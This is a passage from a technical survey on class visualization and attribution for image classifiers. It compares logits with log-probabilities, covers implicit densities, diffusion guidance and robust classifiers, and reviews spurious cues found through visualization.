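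Montavon and colleagues had a similar goal when they combined a log-probability with a separate model of images. A logit also includes a model of images, but it comes from the classifier itself, with the log-sum-exp of the logits serving as log p(x), up to a constant. Ordinary training does not fit this term to the true p(x). Adding the same g(x) to every logit multiplies the implicit density by exp(g(x)), which changes which images are probable without changing any prediction. In guided generation, by contrast, a separate model learns the density from real images.

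Srinivas and Fleuret therefore doubt that logit visualizations explain a classifier's decisions. The images come from the implicit density, so "their utility in interpreting discriminative models may be limited". They advise against using logit gradients for interpretation at all.

### Making the implicit density better or worse

If logits can have arbitrary gradients, it is puzzling that they so often give sensible images and heatmaps. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that ordinary training happens to bring the implicit density close to the real distribution of photographs. To test this, they varied how well the density fits and observed the effect on the images.

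Their tool was score matching, which fits the gradient of a log-density to data without needing Z. Applied to a logit, it minimizes the average over real photographs of

(sum of the logit's second derivatives) + ½ ‖∇z_c‖²

The second term makes the logit nearly flat at each photograph, and the first makes it curve downwards around it. Together they put photographs near peaks of the density. Computing all the second derivatives would be too slow, so Srinivas and Fleuret compared each photograph's logit with that of a slightly noisy copy. They also had to penalize extreme curvature, because otherwise the density tended towards an infinitely sharp peak at every training photograph.

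They trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was trained normally, and the second added a score-matching term to its loss. The third used "anti-score-matching", which rewards upward curvature so that the density fits worse. The fourth added only a penalty on the length of the logit's gradient. For each network, they made class visualizations by gradient ascent on the logits, starting from random images, and tested whether a separately trained classifier recognized the intended class.

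| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Visualizations recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |

None of the images looked realistic, but those from the networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty were smoother and less noisy. The network trained with anti-score-matching classified photographs better than the score-matched one but produced far worse visualizations, so classification accuracy is evidently a poor guide to how good a network's logit images look.

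Srinivas and Fleuret also tested gradients as heatmaps. They replaced the pixels that a heatmap ranked as least relevant with the image's average value and measured how much accuracy the network kept. Gradients from the score-matched and gradient-penalty networks preserved more accuracy than an ordinary network's gradients, even when the ordinary network itself was being tested. This is easier to understand if good gradients mostly reflect what photographs look like, which is the same for both networks.

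The evidence that density caused the improvement is weaker. The gradient penalty, which does not explicitly fit a density, gave better visualizations than score matching. Both methods flatten the logits around photographs, so smoothness alone might explain the improvement. In a wider search over settings, only 41% of one score-matched network's images were recognized, a smaller share than for the ordinary network, while 86% of another's were. Training also changed each network's predictions as well as its logits, so images made from log-probabilities might have improved too, but the experiment used only logits.

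The ordinary network's density was also a poor model of photographs, since it was higher for noisy copies than for the photographs themselves. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared networks' gradients with independent estimates of the real density's gradient. The gradients most closely resembled these estimates in networks that were moderately robust to changes in the image, and did not resemble them in weakly or excessively robust ones. The density reading thus does little to explain why ordinary networks give usable logit images, a question Srinivas and Fleuret leave open.

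### Why training keeps logits nearly centred

The argument about the added function shows what logits could be, but a network acquires its logits by training, which leaves much less freedom. The last layer computes

z_i = w_i · h + b_i

where h stands for the features, w_i for the weights of class i and b_i for its constant. The average logit over all classes is then the average weight vector times h, plus the average constant. If the average weights are close to zero, no large function of the image can be hiding in all the logits at once.

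The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to logit z_i is p_i − y_i, where y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the photograph shows a chicken, the gradients in the earlier example are 0.21 for cat, −0.31 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. The gradients always add up to zero because the probabilities and the y_i each add up to 1.

The gradient for the weights w_i is (p_i − y_i)h. These gradients sum to zero over the classes, so a step of gradient descent changes the individual weight vectors but not their sum. Momentum doesn't change the sum either, because it only combines past gradients, which also sum to zero over the classes. The weight vectors therefore have the same sum at the end of training as at the start.

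At the start, the weights are usually random numbers centred on zero. With 1,000 classes, their average is about 1/√1,000, or 3%, as long as a typical weight vector. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, reduces the average further. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive the whole result from shift invariance, much as physicists derive conservation laws from symmetries. For plain gradient descent, they find that the sum shrinks by a factor of

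exp(−weight decay × learning rate × number of steps)

They checked this on the convolutional network VGG-16, trained on Tiny ImageNet with a learning rate of 0.1 for 100 passes through the data (about 39,000 steps), and the measured sums matched the prediction almost perfectly. By the formula, a weight decay of 0.0005 shrinks the sum to about 14% of its initial value over this training, and a weight decay of 0.005 shrinks it practically to zero.

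Shift invariance explains both why logits could be arbitrary and why ordinary training keeps them nearly centred. Lerma and Lucas avoided this centring by adding a connection with a fixed strength. If the strength had been trainable, the loss would still not have changed it, but weight decay would have gradually removed the connection.

Centred logits explain why subtracting the other classes' average from a logit hardly changes its attribution heatmap. Wang and Wang found this result, as did Piland and colleagues later, and Eriksson and colleagues saw it with birds. If the logits of 200 classes add up to zero, the other 199 average −1/199 of the target's logit, so subtracting that average only makes the logit about 0.5% larger. Eriksson and colleagues attributed the result to the tiny factor that multiplies each of the other classes, but 199 tiny contributions can add up to a large one if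 they reinforce one another, as they would in Lerma and Lucas's altered network.

### Where the derivation breaks down

The main exception is Adam, whose divisor differs from weight to weight, so the classes' updates no longer add up to zero. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) measured the effect in small language models, where the classes are the possible next words or word pieces. With Adam, the average weight vector was 63% to 82% as long as a typical one. With a modified Adam that uses a common divisor for all the classes, it was 1% to 3% as long.

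The divisors differ so much in language models because some words are thousands of times as common as others. ImageNet's classes have similar numbers of photographs, so the drift should be smaller there, but this needs measuring, particularly for vision transformers, which researchers usually train with a version of Adam.

Rounding can also break the balance. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines very long training without weight decay, including several image classifiers on CIFAR-10. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct class's logit leads all the others by about 16, the computer rounds its gradient to exactly zero. The other classes' gradients remain slightly above zero, so the average weights start to drift. The drift reinforces itself, and eventually even the correct class's logit can become very negative while the network still classifies the photograph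 correctly. Subtracting the average gradient at every step restored the balance and eliminated the sudden jumps in the loss that Liu and colleagues had traced to the drift.

### Subtracting the mean logit

Instead of relying on training, one can centre the logits directly. The centred logit is the target's logit minus the mean of all the logits:

z_c − (z_1 + … + z_K) / K = log p_c − (log p_1 + … + log p_K) / K

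The two sides are equal because the log-sum-exp cancels. The right side contains only probabilities, so the predictions determine the centred logit. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the chicken's centred logit at 1.03.

Language-model researchers already use centring to stop logits from growing out of control. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, subtract the average weight vector from every class's weights after each training step. This makes the mean logit zero without changing the probabilities or the loss. *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers* (2026) proves that neither changes in exact arithmetic. For a class visualization, subtracting the mean of the logits themselves is safer because it also removes a shift added after the last layer, like the one in the altered VGG19.

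In the shark classifier, centring changes water's weights for shark, ray and deer from 3, 3 and 0 to 1, 1 and −2. Water then counts moderately for a shark or a ray and strongly against a deer. The log-probability gives water these same weights when all three classes are equally likely. Its weights change as some classes become more likely than others, but the centred logit's weights stay the same, and the centred logit never saturates.

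Centring also gives a definite answer to the question about suppression. In the example where the logits went from 2, 4 and 1 to either 2, 0 and 1 or 6, 4 and 5, both outcomes have the same centred logits, so in both the target's centred logit rises by 1.33 and the leading rival's falls by 2.67. Centred logits add up to zero, so the target's can rise only if the others fall by the same total amount. Maximizing a logit therefore still involves the other classes, which Simonyan and colleagues wanted to leave out. With 999 rivals, this constrains each one only weakly, but the logit still compares the target with the average class.

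That average depends on which classes the classifier has. More than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so dogs make up over a tenth of the average. Centring also does little to solve the hartebeest problem, because a feature that the hartebeest shares with only a few other antelopes barely affects the average.

Centring the logits does not turn the implicit density into a model of photographs. For centred logits, the log-sum-exp equals minus the average log-probability of the classes. The density is therefore high for images where the classifier gives most classes extremely low probabilities, which may have little to do with whether they look like photographs.

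### A test with planted triggers

Whether logits or probabilities are more informative in ordinary networks is partly an empirical question. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) tested this for attribution, using classifiers whose predictions had a known cause. The researchers added a pattern, the trigger, to some training images and relabelled them as one target class. The trained network then predicted that class whenever the trigger was present, so a good heatmap should mark the trigger.

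They compared nine attribution methods on networks for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of traffic signs. Each method ranked the pixels of an image containing a trigger, and they replaced the top-ranked pixels with those from the clean original. They then checked how often the network still predicted the target class and how much of the trigger the method had found.

Whether logits or probabilities worked better depended on the method. Grad-CAM and a related method did better with probabilities. Methods that add up gradients along a path of images, such as integrated gradients, did better with logits. Methods that use the gradient at the image more directly gave mixed results, although they found more of the trigger with logits. This is nearly the reverse of Lerma and Lucas's advice to use logits for Grad-CAM and probabilities for integrated gradients.

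The gap between logits and probabilities narrowed as the number of classes grew. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the softmax spreading probability over more classes, but the three datasets also contain different images, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

Saturation should not affect Grad-CAM's ranking in this test. Grad-CAM uses the gradient at a single image, so the factor p(1 − p) makes the whole heatmap fainter without changing the order of the pixels, unless the gradient is small enough to round to zero. Its better results with probabilities therefore suggest that accounting for the rival classes helped. The factor does matter for integrated gradients, because it changes along the path and gives almost no weight to images whose probability is close to 0 or 1. A class visualization also passes through many images with different probabilities, so in this respect it resembles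 integrated gradients more than Grad-CAM.

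## Does the choice matter when the image is held close to natural images?

Much of the trouble with probabilities so far has involved images that look nothing like photographs. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert prefer logits, but they add that a strong enough generative model fixes the problem with probabilities, whatever its cause. With such a model, they write, probabilities can be "a very principled thing to optimize", and the principle comes from the theory of sampling.

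### Sampling images of a class

Drawing samples from p(x | c), the density of images x in class c, gives a varied set of images instead of the single highest-scoring one. Each image appears as often as it would among real photographs of the class. A standard method is to repeatedly take a small step up the gradient of the log-density and add random noise. The noise stops the image from settling on the nearest peak.

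Nguyen and colleagues built *Plug & Play Generative Networks* on this method. As before, Bayes' rule splits log p(x | c) into log p(x) and log p(c | x), apart from a constant, so each step is

new image = old image + ε ∇log p(x) + ε ∇log p(c | x) + noise

The first gradient makes the image look more like photographs in general, and the second makes the classifier more confident in the target class. The classifier's estimate of p(c | x) is the softmax probability, so the objective that matches the second gradient is the log of that probability. The paper calls the logit's gradient "not quite the right term" because it leaves out the gradient of the log-sum-exp.

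Older methods are special cases of the formula. Without the first gradient and the noise, it reduces to plain gradient ascent, which produces unrecognizable images. An L2 penalty amounts to assuming that photographs follow a bell curve around the grey average image, which is a very crude p(x).

But in practice Nguyen and colleagues did not follow the formula closely, so the derivation justifies the form of their objective but not the weights that gave the best pictures. Their better versions searched over the codes of an image generator, with the first gradient keeping the codes typical. They multiplied this gradient by 0.00001 and the class gradient by 1, whereas exact sampling would weight the two equally. They had found that separate multipliers worked better, and that a large multiplier on the first gradient produced generic images instead of images of the class. The noise was also far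 too weak for exact sampling, which calls for a standard deviation of about 1.4 when the multiplier is 1. The version with the best images used 10⁻¹⁷. Their method is therefore closer to gradient ascent on the log-probability inside a generator than to sampling from p(x | c).

### Counting the image density twice

Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that a logit can also act as a joint log-density of images and classes. If it does, it already contains log p(x), so adding an image prior counts the density of images twice.

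An example with a single feature shows the effect. Suppose each photograph has a stripe score, which averages 0 over all photographs with a standard deviation of 2. Among zebra photographs, it averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1. Both follow bell curves, and one photograph in ten shows a zebra. If the classifier's probabilities are exactly right, and its logits are also an exact log-density, the objectives peak at these stripe scores:

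| Objective | Stripe score at the peak |
|---|---|
| Log-probability | 4.0 |
| Log-probability + log p(x) | 3.0 |
| Logit | 3.0 |
| Logit + log p(x) | 2.4 |

Maximizing the log-probability alone gives an image with more stripes than the average zebra, because extra stripes distinguish zebras from other classes. The probability of "zebra" rises from 0.62 at a stripe score of 3, the average for zebras, to 0.90 at 4. Adding log p(x) moves the peak back to 3, since images with so many stripes are rare. The logit alone already peaks at 3, so adding log p(x) moves its peak too far towards the average photograph and gives a zebra with too few stripes.

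For any classifier, the logit with an image prior equals

log p(c | x) + log p(x) + log-sum-exp of the logits

The first two terms are the objective from the sampling derivation, and the third is the surplus. The surplus duplicates log p(x) only if the classifier's logits model the distribution of images. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) describes joint energy models, which are trained to fit the logits to that distribution as well as to the labels. For these models, double counting is a real error. Ordinary training does not control the surplus term, so with an ordinary classifier the term may distort the image in some other way, or hardly at all.

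The log-probability saturates once the classifier is nearly certain, and the prior alone then shapes the rest of the image. With the logit objective, the surplus term should let the classifier keep influencing the image. This could be an advantage, even though the sampling derivation doesn't include that term.

### Joint and conditional guidance

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, tested what happens between the two objectives. They guided diffusion models with ordinary ImageNet classifiers from PyTorch, showing the classifier the model's current prediction of the finished image instead of the noisy one. They split the log-probability into a joint part, which is the logit, and a marginal part, which is the log-sum-exp, and weakened the second:

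z_c − log(exp(τz_1) + … + exp(τz_K))

The number τ is called a temperature. At τ = 1, the expression is the log-probability. As τ approaches 0, the second term stops depending on the image, so only the logit's gradient remains.

| τ | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.20 |
| 0.8 | 5.62 |
| 0.7 | 5.45 |
| 0.5 | 5.27 |
| 0.3 | 5.30 |

Moving from the log-probability towards the logit improved FID by 15%, and most of the gain came by τ = 0.7. The difference between the last two rows is too small to mean much, and the table doesn't include the pure logit.

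Ma and colleagues explain the gain with a mixture of Gaussians, in which each class is a cloud of points around its own centre. If all the clouds are round and equally wide, the gradient of the joint density points at the centre of the target class. The gradient of the conditional probability is a weighted sum of the directions from each other class's centre to the target's, so it points away from the other classes and may lead to a region with hardly any images. For example, if two classes are centred at −1 and 1, the probability of the class at 1 keeps rising as the point moves to 5 or 10, far beyond either cloud.

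This explains why maximizing the log-probability works poorly on its own. But a diffusion model adds its own gradient. In the same Gaussian mixture, the exact gradient of log p(x) cancels the rival terms, so the sum of the two gradients points straight at the target's centre. Adding the joint gradient to the gradient of log p(x) instead would count the density twice, as in the zebra example. The Gaussian result therefore doesn't support using logits when the image prior is accurate.

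A better explanation is that ordinary guidance fades. In one run of 250 steps that produced a dog, the classifier's gradient at τ = 1 faded over the last 50 steps. At τ = 0.5, it showed the dog's outline more and more clearly until the end. This matches the formula, in which the gradient approaches (1 − τ) times the logit's gradient as the class's probability approaches 1. That limit is zero for τ = 1 and half the logit's gradient for τ = 0.5. Li and colleagues had seen the same fading and countered it by rescaling the guidance.

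Lowering τ both weakens the rival terms and strengthens the late guidance, so the table cannot show which change helped. In a separate test, Ma and colleagues changed only the guidance strength, increasing it most in the middle of the process, and FID improved from 5.57 to 5.24. Strength alone evidently makes a difference, though this test did not target the last steps.

These diffusion models also received the class label, so they were already approximating p(x | c) without a classifier. Adding a classifier term therefore counts the class twice, and the sampling derivation no longer favours the log-probability over the logit. FID measures how closely the images resemble real photographs, regardless of whether they show what the classifier has learned. The gain still suggests that the objective can matter with a strong prior. Tan's comparison on point clouds had too many other problems to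 settle the question.

Strong guidance can make images exaggerated and less varied. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance*, analyse mixtures of Gaussians, assuming the model has the true densities. They prove that guidance with the log-probability never lowers the probability of the target class if the class centres lie in sufficiently different directions. They also prove that it never makes the samples more varied. In a plot with three classes, stronger guidance moves the samples away from the other two classes and packs them more tightly. These samples exaggerate the class, like the zebra with too many stripes. Such an image may be useful for seeing what distinguishes a class, but it is not a typical member.

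Wu and colleagues also found a case in which strong guidance fails. They placed three clouds in a row and guided the samples towards the middle one. Weak guidance drew the samples towards the centre, but guidance above a threshold that depends on the step sizes split the middle cloud in two. The same might happen to a class whose features lie between those of two rival classes, although photographs are far more complicated than this example.

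### Robust classifiers as a built-in prior

Adversarial training is an alternative to adding a prior to the objective. It changes the classifier so that its gradients produce recognizable features. At each training step, an inner optimization searches for the small change to a photograph that raises the loss most. The network then learns to classify the changed photograph correctly, so it can't rely on patterns that a tiny change would destroy.

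Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to generate images without a generator or a smoothness penalty. The images are diverse and clearly show the intended classes. The objective was the log-probability of the target class, which also depends on the logits of all the rival classes. The paper describes the method as maximizing "class scores", which could mean logits, but its formula minimizes the loss for the target label. The section on filling in missing regions of a photograph specifies that this loss is cross-entropy.

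The log-probability rewards lowering the rivals' logits in the same proportions as the raw probability does, yet these images were not poor. This suggests that including the rivals is not enough to ruin a class visualization.

The result may also apply to the log-odds, the objective that best separates suppression from saturation. For ImageNet, Santurkar and colleagues took 60 steps with a step size of 1 and kept the image within a distance of 40 from its starting point. Optimizers of this kind usually rescale every gradient to the same length, and these settings suggest that theirs did too. If so, the rescaled gradient did not shrink as the classifier became certain, and the image followed the same path as it would have with the log-odds. The images show that an objective that includes rival classes can work, but Santurkar and colleagues did not try logits, so we can't tell whether it works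 as well as an objective that leaves those classes out.

They also do not rule out suppression as the cause of the poor images in 2013. An ordinary network's logits respond to faint patterns, so an optimizer may be able to lower a rival class's score without visibly changing the image. In a robust network, lowering a rival's score should also require a visible change, such as removing the rival's colours or shapes. Suppression may therefore be harmful in an ordinary network even if it is harmless in a robust one.

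The starting images also helped. For each class, Santurkar and colleagues fitted a multivariate normal distribution to photographs of the class, shrunk to a quarter of their width and height, and drew blurry starting images from it. These images already have some of the class's colours and rough layout. The distance limit of 40 keeps the result fairly close to the starting image. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 image, a distance of 40 changes each colour value by about 0.1 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The limit is still 13 times the distance that the network was trained to resist.

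The images were not fully realistic. Their FID, where lower is better, was 36.0, compared with 7.4 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. They scored higher than BigGAN, 259 against 233, on the Inception Score, which rewards images that another classifier labels confidently. Santurkar and colleagues suggest this is because their images are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too. Robustness also doesn't guarantee that the image shows the object. One robust network, trained only to tell horses from zebras, seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, and using it to turn zebras into horses did not give convincing results.

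Later work supports the idea that robustness acts as a prior. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that maximizing a class's probability produces meaningful features with a robust classifier, but imperceptible and meaningless changes with an ordinary one. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) describes a possible reason, using a density computed from a classifier's logits. After adversarial training, adversarial examples lie in regions of higher density, close to unaltered photographs. An optimizer that maximizes a robust network's score is then less likely to leave the region of natural images.

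The drawback is that robust training produces a different classifier. Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet network was only 45% accurate, so it must have learned something quite different from an ordinary ResNet-50. Its images are evidence only about that network and cannot replace a visualization of the ordinary one.

### What recent methods maximize

Recent methods still maximize different objectives, and the choice varies partly with the strength of the prior. Two methods that constrain the image only loosely, one by Fel et al. and one by Zhu and Cangelosi, maximize logits. *DEXTER*, which imposes a stronger prior by prompting Stable Diffusion, maximizes the log-probability for classes and the raw activation for units inside the network.

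In preliminary experiments with DEXTER, the gradient that reached the prompt was too small for reliable progress, so a second training signal was added that favours the words with the best scores so far. Switching to logits might not have helped, because the log-probability already avoids the raw probability's weak gradient at the start, and the gradient also had to pass back through the image generator and a language model.

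Changing the prior can have a very large effect even when the objective stays the same. Fel and colleagues made 500 logit visualizations of a ResNet and tested other classifiers on them. MobileNet recognized the intended class in 93% of the images made with their constraint and in 36% of those made with the older Fourier method. For VGG16, the figures were 90% and 20%. Nobody has reported a gap this large from switching between logits and log-probabilities on ImageNet with the prior held fixed, though hardly anyone has looked for one.

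Some recent work does not use class scores. Görgün and colleagues match the statistics of real photographs, as described earlier. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualizes features inside a diffusion model by starting from images that already contain them and maximizing their activation. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also visualizes internal features, but its argument applies to any score, including a logit.

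| Method | What keeps the image natural | Objective for a class |
|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues | Fixed wave strengths | Logit |
| Zhu and Cangelosi | Fourier parameterization, random transformations | Logit |
| *DEXTER* | Stable Diffusion, steered by words | Log-probability |
| Görgün and colleagues | Feature statistics of real photographs | No class score |
| *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* | Starting image, several penalties | None (internal features) |
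| Zhou and colleagues | Diffusion model | None (internal features) |

Zhou and colleagues ask for a whole distribution of images instead of a single best one. Among all distributions with a given average score, they choose the one that differs least from natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The solution gives each image a density proportional to

p(x) × exp(β × score(x))

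where a larger β demands a higher average score. If the score is the log-probability and β is 1, this is p(x) × p(c | x), so it reproduces the sampling derivation. If the score is a logit, it gives the least unusual set of images with a given average logit. On this view, a logit with an image prior isn't a botched attempt to sample photographs of the class. It answers another question, in which the density of images enters only once. The answer still depends on the arbitrary function that one can add to every logit without changing the predictions.

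Optimizing and sampling can give very different pictures because the image with the highest probability density can be untypical. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has only about 600. Zhou and colleagues tested their sampler on 100 features of the vision model DINOv3, adjusting each method to reach a similar activation. Four people rated how clearly each set of images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. The sampler averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for the method of Fel and colleagues and 1.95 for an earlier method that steers a diffusion model with prompts. The comparison changes the prior as well as replacing optimization with sampling, so the gain may come from either change.

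Research that edits photographs also uses the sampling derivation. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) repeats it to explain how a classifier can steer a diffusion model. The log-probability is therefore still the standard choice when the prior is a model of p(x), while logits remain common when the prior only constrains the image.

### Details that come from the prior

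Fel and colleagues avoid generative models because they consider it impossible to separate the classifier's contribution from the prior's. If p(x) and p(c | x) in the sampling formula were both perfect, the samples would be indistinguishable from ordinary photographs of the class, and would include everything that usually appears in those photographs, whether or not the classifier uses it.

Suppose a classifier recognizes an antelope only by its long horns, and 90% of photographs with such horns show dry grass, compared with 20% of all photographs. About 90% of the samples will then contain dry grass, because the prior has learned that it goes with horns. Someone who sees the samples could easily conclude that the classifier relies on grass. Switching from log-probabilities to logits would not help, since grass affects neither.

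Görgün and colleagues don't use a generator, but they face a similar problem. Matching the features of bird photographs can reproduce grass from the photographs, even when the unit being visualized responds only to beaks. They reduce this effect by weighting each feature by its estimated relevance to the unit. For classes, however, their standard method matches a random selection of photographs from the class, and they report the weighted version separately.

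A prior can also leave things out. When Nguyen and colleagues paired the generator in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* with a classifier of places, it could draw some scenes that were absent from its training photographs, such as hotel rooms. But when they used captions instead of classes, it did badly on people and giraffes, which were not among its training categories. If a classifier uses a feature that the generator cannot draw, the image will not show it.

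Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method's natural-image prior may hide evidence that the model uses but that does not look natural. For example, a generator that produces only realistic photographs would not have revealed that CaffeNet classifies static as a bell pepper.

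## What contextual and spurious cues have class visualizations revealed?

In June 2015, the Google blog post *Inceptionism* showed four images optimized for the class "dumbbell", in which the dumbbells had muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from random noise and used a prior that kept neighbouring pixels correlated, as they are in photographs. They suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and regarded the result as a training mishap that visualization could help correct.

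The arms almost certainly came from the classifier, because such a simple prior cannot produce an arm. But the post doesn't identify the network or the score that the optimizer maximized, and it reports no further test. The images suggest that arms raised the dumbbell score, which makes them a contextual cue, but they don't show that arms caused errors, which would make them a spurious cue as well. One could check by testing the network on photographs of dumbbells on a rack and of arms without dumbbells. A network could classify all of these correctly and still produce the same images, since an optimizer adds whatever raises the score, even if the classifier doesn't need it.

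### A caption without its bird

Nguyen and colleagues did make such a check when they visualized a captioning network, which describes a photograph in a sentence. They searched the codes of an image generator for pictures that would make the network write "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search produced only branches and trees, without any birds. The generator was trained on ImageNet, which includes dozens of bird species, so it could presumably have drawn one. The survey doesn't specify how they scored the sentence.

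They then tested the network on real photographs from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The network correctly described a photograph of a bird on a branch. When they erased the bird in Photoshop, the network still described a bird. A branch is often helpful context, for example when a bird is small or half hidden by leaves, but in the edited photograph it was a spurious cue.

This is stronger evidence than the dumbbell images, though the survey shows only one edited photograph, and editing can leave traces of the erased object. Unedited photographs of bare branches would be a better test. The cause is also uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the part of the network that analyses the image or the part that writes the sentence may have learned to associate branches with birds.

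Visualization can also suggest what a network ignores. Nguyen and colleagues describe an optimized video for a network that recognizes activities, such as playing basketball. The frames looked like separate pictures of the activity, with no continuous movement between them. In a follow-up test, shuffling the frames of real videos left the network's top labels similar, so it evidently recognized activities mainly from still pictures. It may have relied on the players, the ball or the court, but this test cannot distinguish between them.

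### A network with the wrong colours

In another case from the survey, the researchers deliberately trained CaffeNet on ImageNet photographs with the wrong colours, to imitate a programming bug that scrambles the input colours. They put the colour channels in the order blue, red, green instead of the usual red, green, blue, which turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red. Such a bug may be hard to notice from accuracy, because the test photographs have the same wrong colours as the training photographs. A heatmap may not reveal it either, since it shows where the evidence is but not its colour.

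Nguyen and colleagues visualized the classes by maximizing logits through an image generator, and the resulting images had the scrambled colours. They already knew that a bug was the cause, so they needed no follow-up test. They were surprised that their generator could produce such unrealistic colours. This is mildly reassuring about image priors, because a generator limited to natural colours would have hidden the bug.

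The wrong colours match this network's training data, in which ripe strawberries are green, so they are neither context nor a spurious cue in the usual sense. They would cause errors only if someone later gave the network photographs with the channels in the correct order.

### Teeth, baseballs and noodles

A visualization of a single class can mix the cue of interest with many others. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* instead compares two classes, using features inside GoogLeNet. The researchers recorded these features for a million ImageNet photographs, averaged similar sets of features and optimized an image, or icon, for each average. They also estimated how much each average contributed to every class's logit by multiplying each feature by the rate at which it raised that logit and adding up the results. To compare two classes, they subtracted one class's estimate from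 the other's and arranged the icons by the difference. The arrangement shows which icons favour one class over the other, although the icons are not class visualizations.

The comparison of "snorkel" with "scuba diver" included an icon of something round, shiny and metallic on the "scuba diver" side. The same features strongly supported "steam locomotive", and the researchers concluded that the network was using its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. For "grey whale" and "great white shark", they found features that responded both to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. For "frying pan" and "wok", the clearest difference was the food, with noodles on the "wok" side.

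They tested these ideas by pasting small pictures into photographs. A small baseball changed a grey whale's top label to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Adding noodles to a frying pan was less effective at lowering the "frying pan" score. This fits the comparison, in which the noodle icons were closer to the middle and so favoured the wok less strongly.

Only the noodles are a clear case of misleading context. The researchers suspect that the training photographs contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. Air tanks are good evidence of a scuba diver because they are part of the diver's equipment, but the detector also responds to locomotives. Baseballs resemble part of a shark but don't appear with sharks in photographs, so people may not think to apply the usual remedy for a spurious cue in advance, which is to collect photographs in which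 the cue and the class appear separately.

In the larger test, the researchers pasted each of ten pictures onto 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The classifier's prediction changed to the intended class for about two in five photographs, and for about half when the researchers chose the most effective corner and size for each photograph. They also pasted in random noise to check that the pictures did more than cover up evidence for the original class.

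These rates are high, given that an ImageNet classifier could have switched to any of 998 other classes. But the researchers stress that many comparisons don't lead to an effective picture, and they tested only GoogLeNet. The rates cover only cues that people had already picked as promising, so they don't measure how common such cues are.

### A search through ImageNet

Researchers have to examine many classes in the same way to find out how common such cues are. Singla and Feizi (2021) began *Salient ImageNet* with 232 ImageNet classes, including those on which several networks were most and least accurate. They call a feature "core" if it is always part of the object, and "spurious" if it tends to accompany the object but is not part of it, such as fingers for "band aid". Their "spurious" features therefore include helpful context as well as cues that cause errors.

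They took their features from the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. For each class, they multiplied each feature's average value by its weight in the class's logit and kept the five features with the largest products. Five crowd workers then judged whether each feature represented the main object, a separate object or the background. For each feature, the workers saw the five photographs where its value was highest, heatmaps of where it was active, and versions of the photographs that an optimizer had altered to increase it.

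The altered photographs helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. In one example, the heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it. Altering the photograph to maximize the feature exaggerated the wires, which showed that the feature responded to the wires, not the cougar. This method maximized a single feature rather than a class score, and it started from a photograph that already contained the cue.

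The workers classified 160 of the 1,160 features as lying outside the object, including all five features for each of "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the search to all 1,000 classes and found at least one such feature for 357 of them.

Whether a feature is context depends on the class. Singla and colleagues found a feature that probably represents mountains. It lies outside the object for "alpine ibex", "marmot" and "ski", but is essential for "valley" and "volcano". Context can also be the best evidence available. For example, a bright flame may hide the matchstick beneath it, but is still evidence that the matchstick is there.

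### What noise on the background does

Singla and Feizi measured how much a network relies on each feature by adding noise to the part of the photograph where the feature was active, keeping the noise weak enough that the content stayed recognizable. They tested an ordinary ResNet-50 instead of the robust network from which they had taken the features.

The most striking result was for "drake", a male duck. The network correctly classified 95.4% of the unaltered photographs, but that accuracy depended heavily on context. Adding noise to any of the contextual features, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to any part of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6.

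Singla and Feizi found 34 classes in which noise on some contextual feature reduced accuracy by at least 20% more than noise on some part of the object. This comparison is lenient because it can match the most damaging contextual feature with the least damaging part. A network that recognizes a duck by its head, wings and tail may lose little when noise covers only the head. When Singla and Feizi added noise to all the known contextual regions at once, accuracy fell by about as much as when they added it to all the known object regions, in each of four ordinary networks.

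Adding noise to the water removes a cue, but it may also make the water resemble some other texture and so raise the score of another class. The test shows that the network is worse at classifying ducks when the water is noisy, but not that it would classify an empty pond as a duck.

Singla and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 42 networks and found that adversarial training made ResNets more sensitive to contextual features. Images made from robust networks may therefore exaggerate how much an ordinary network depends on context.

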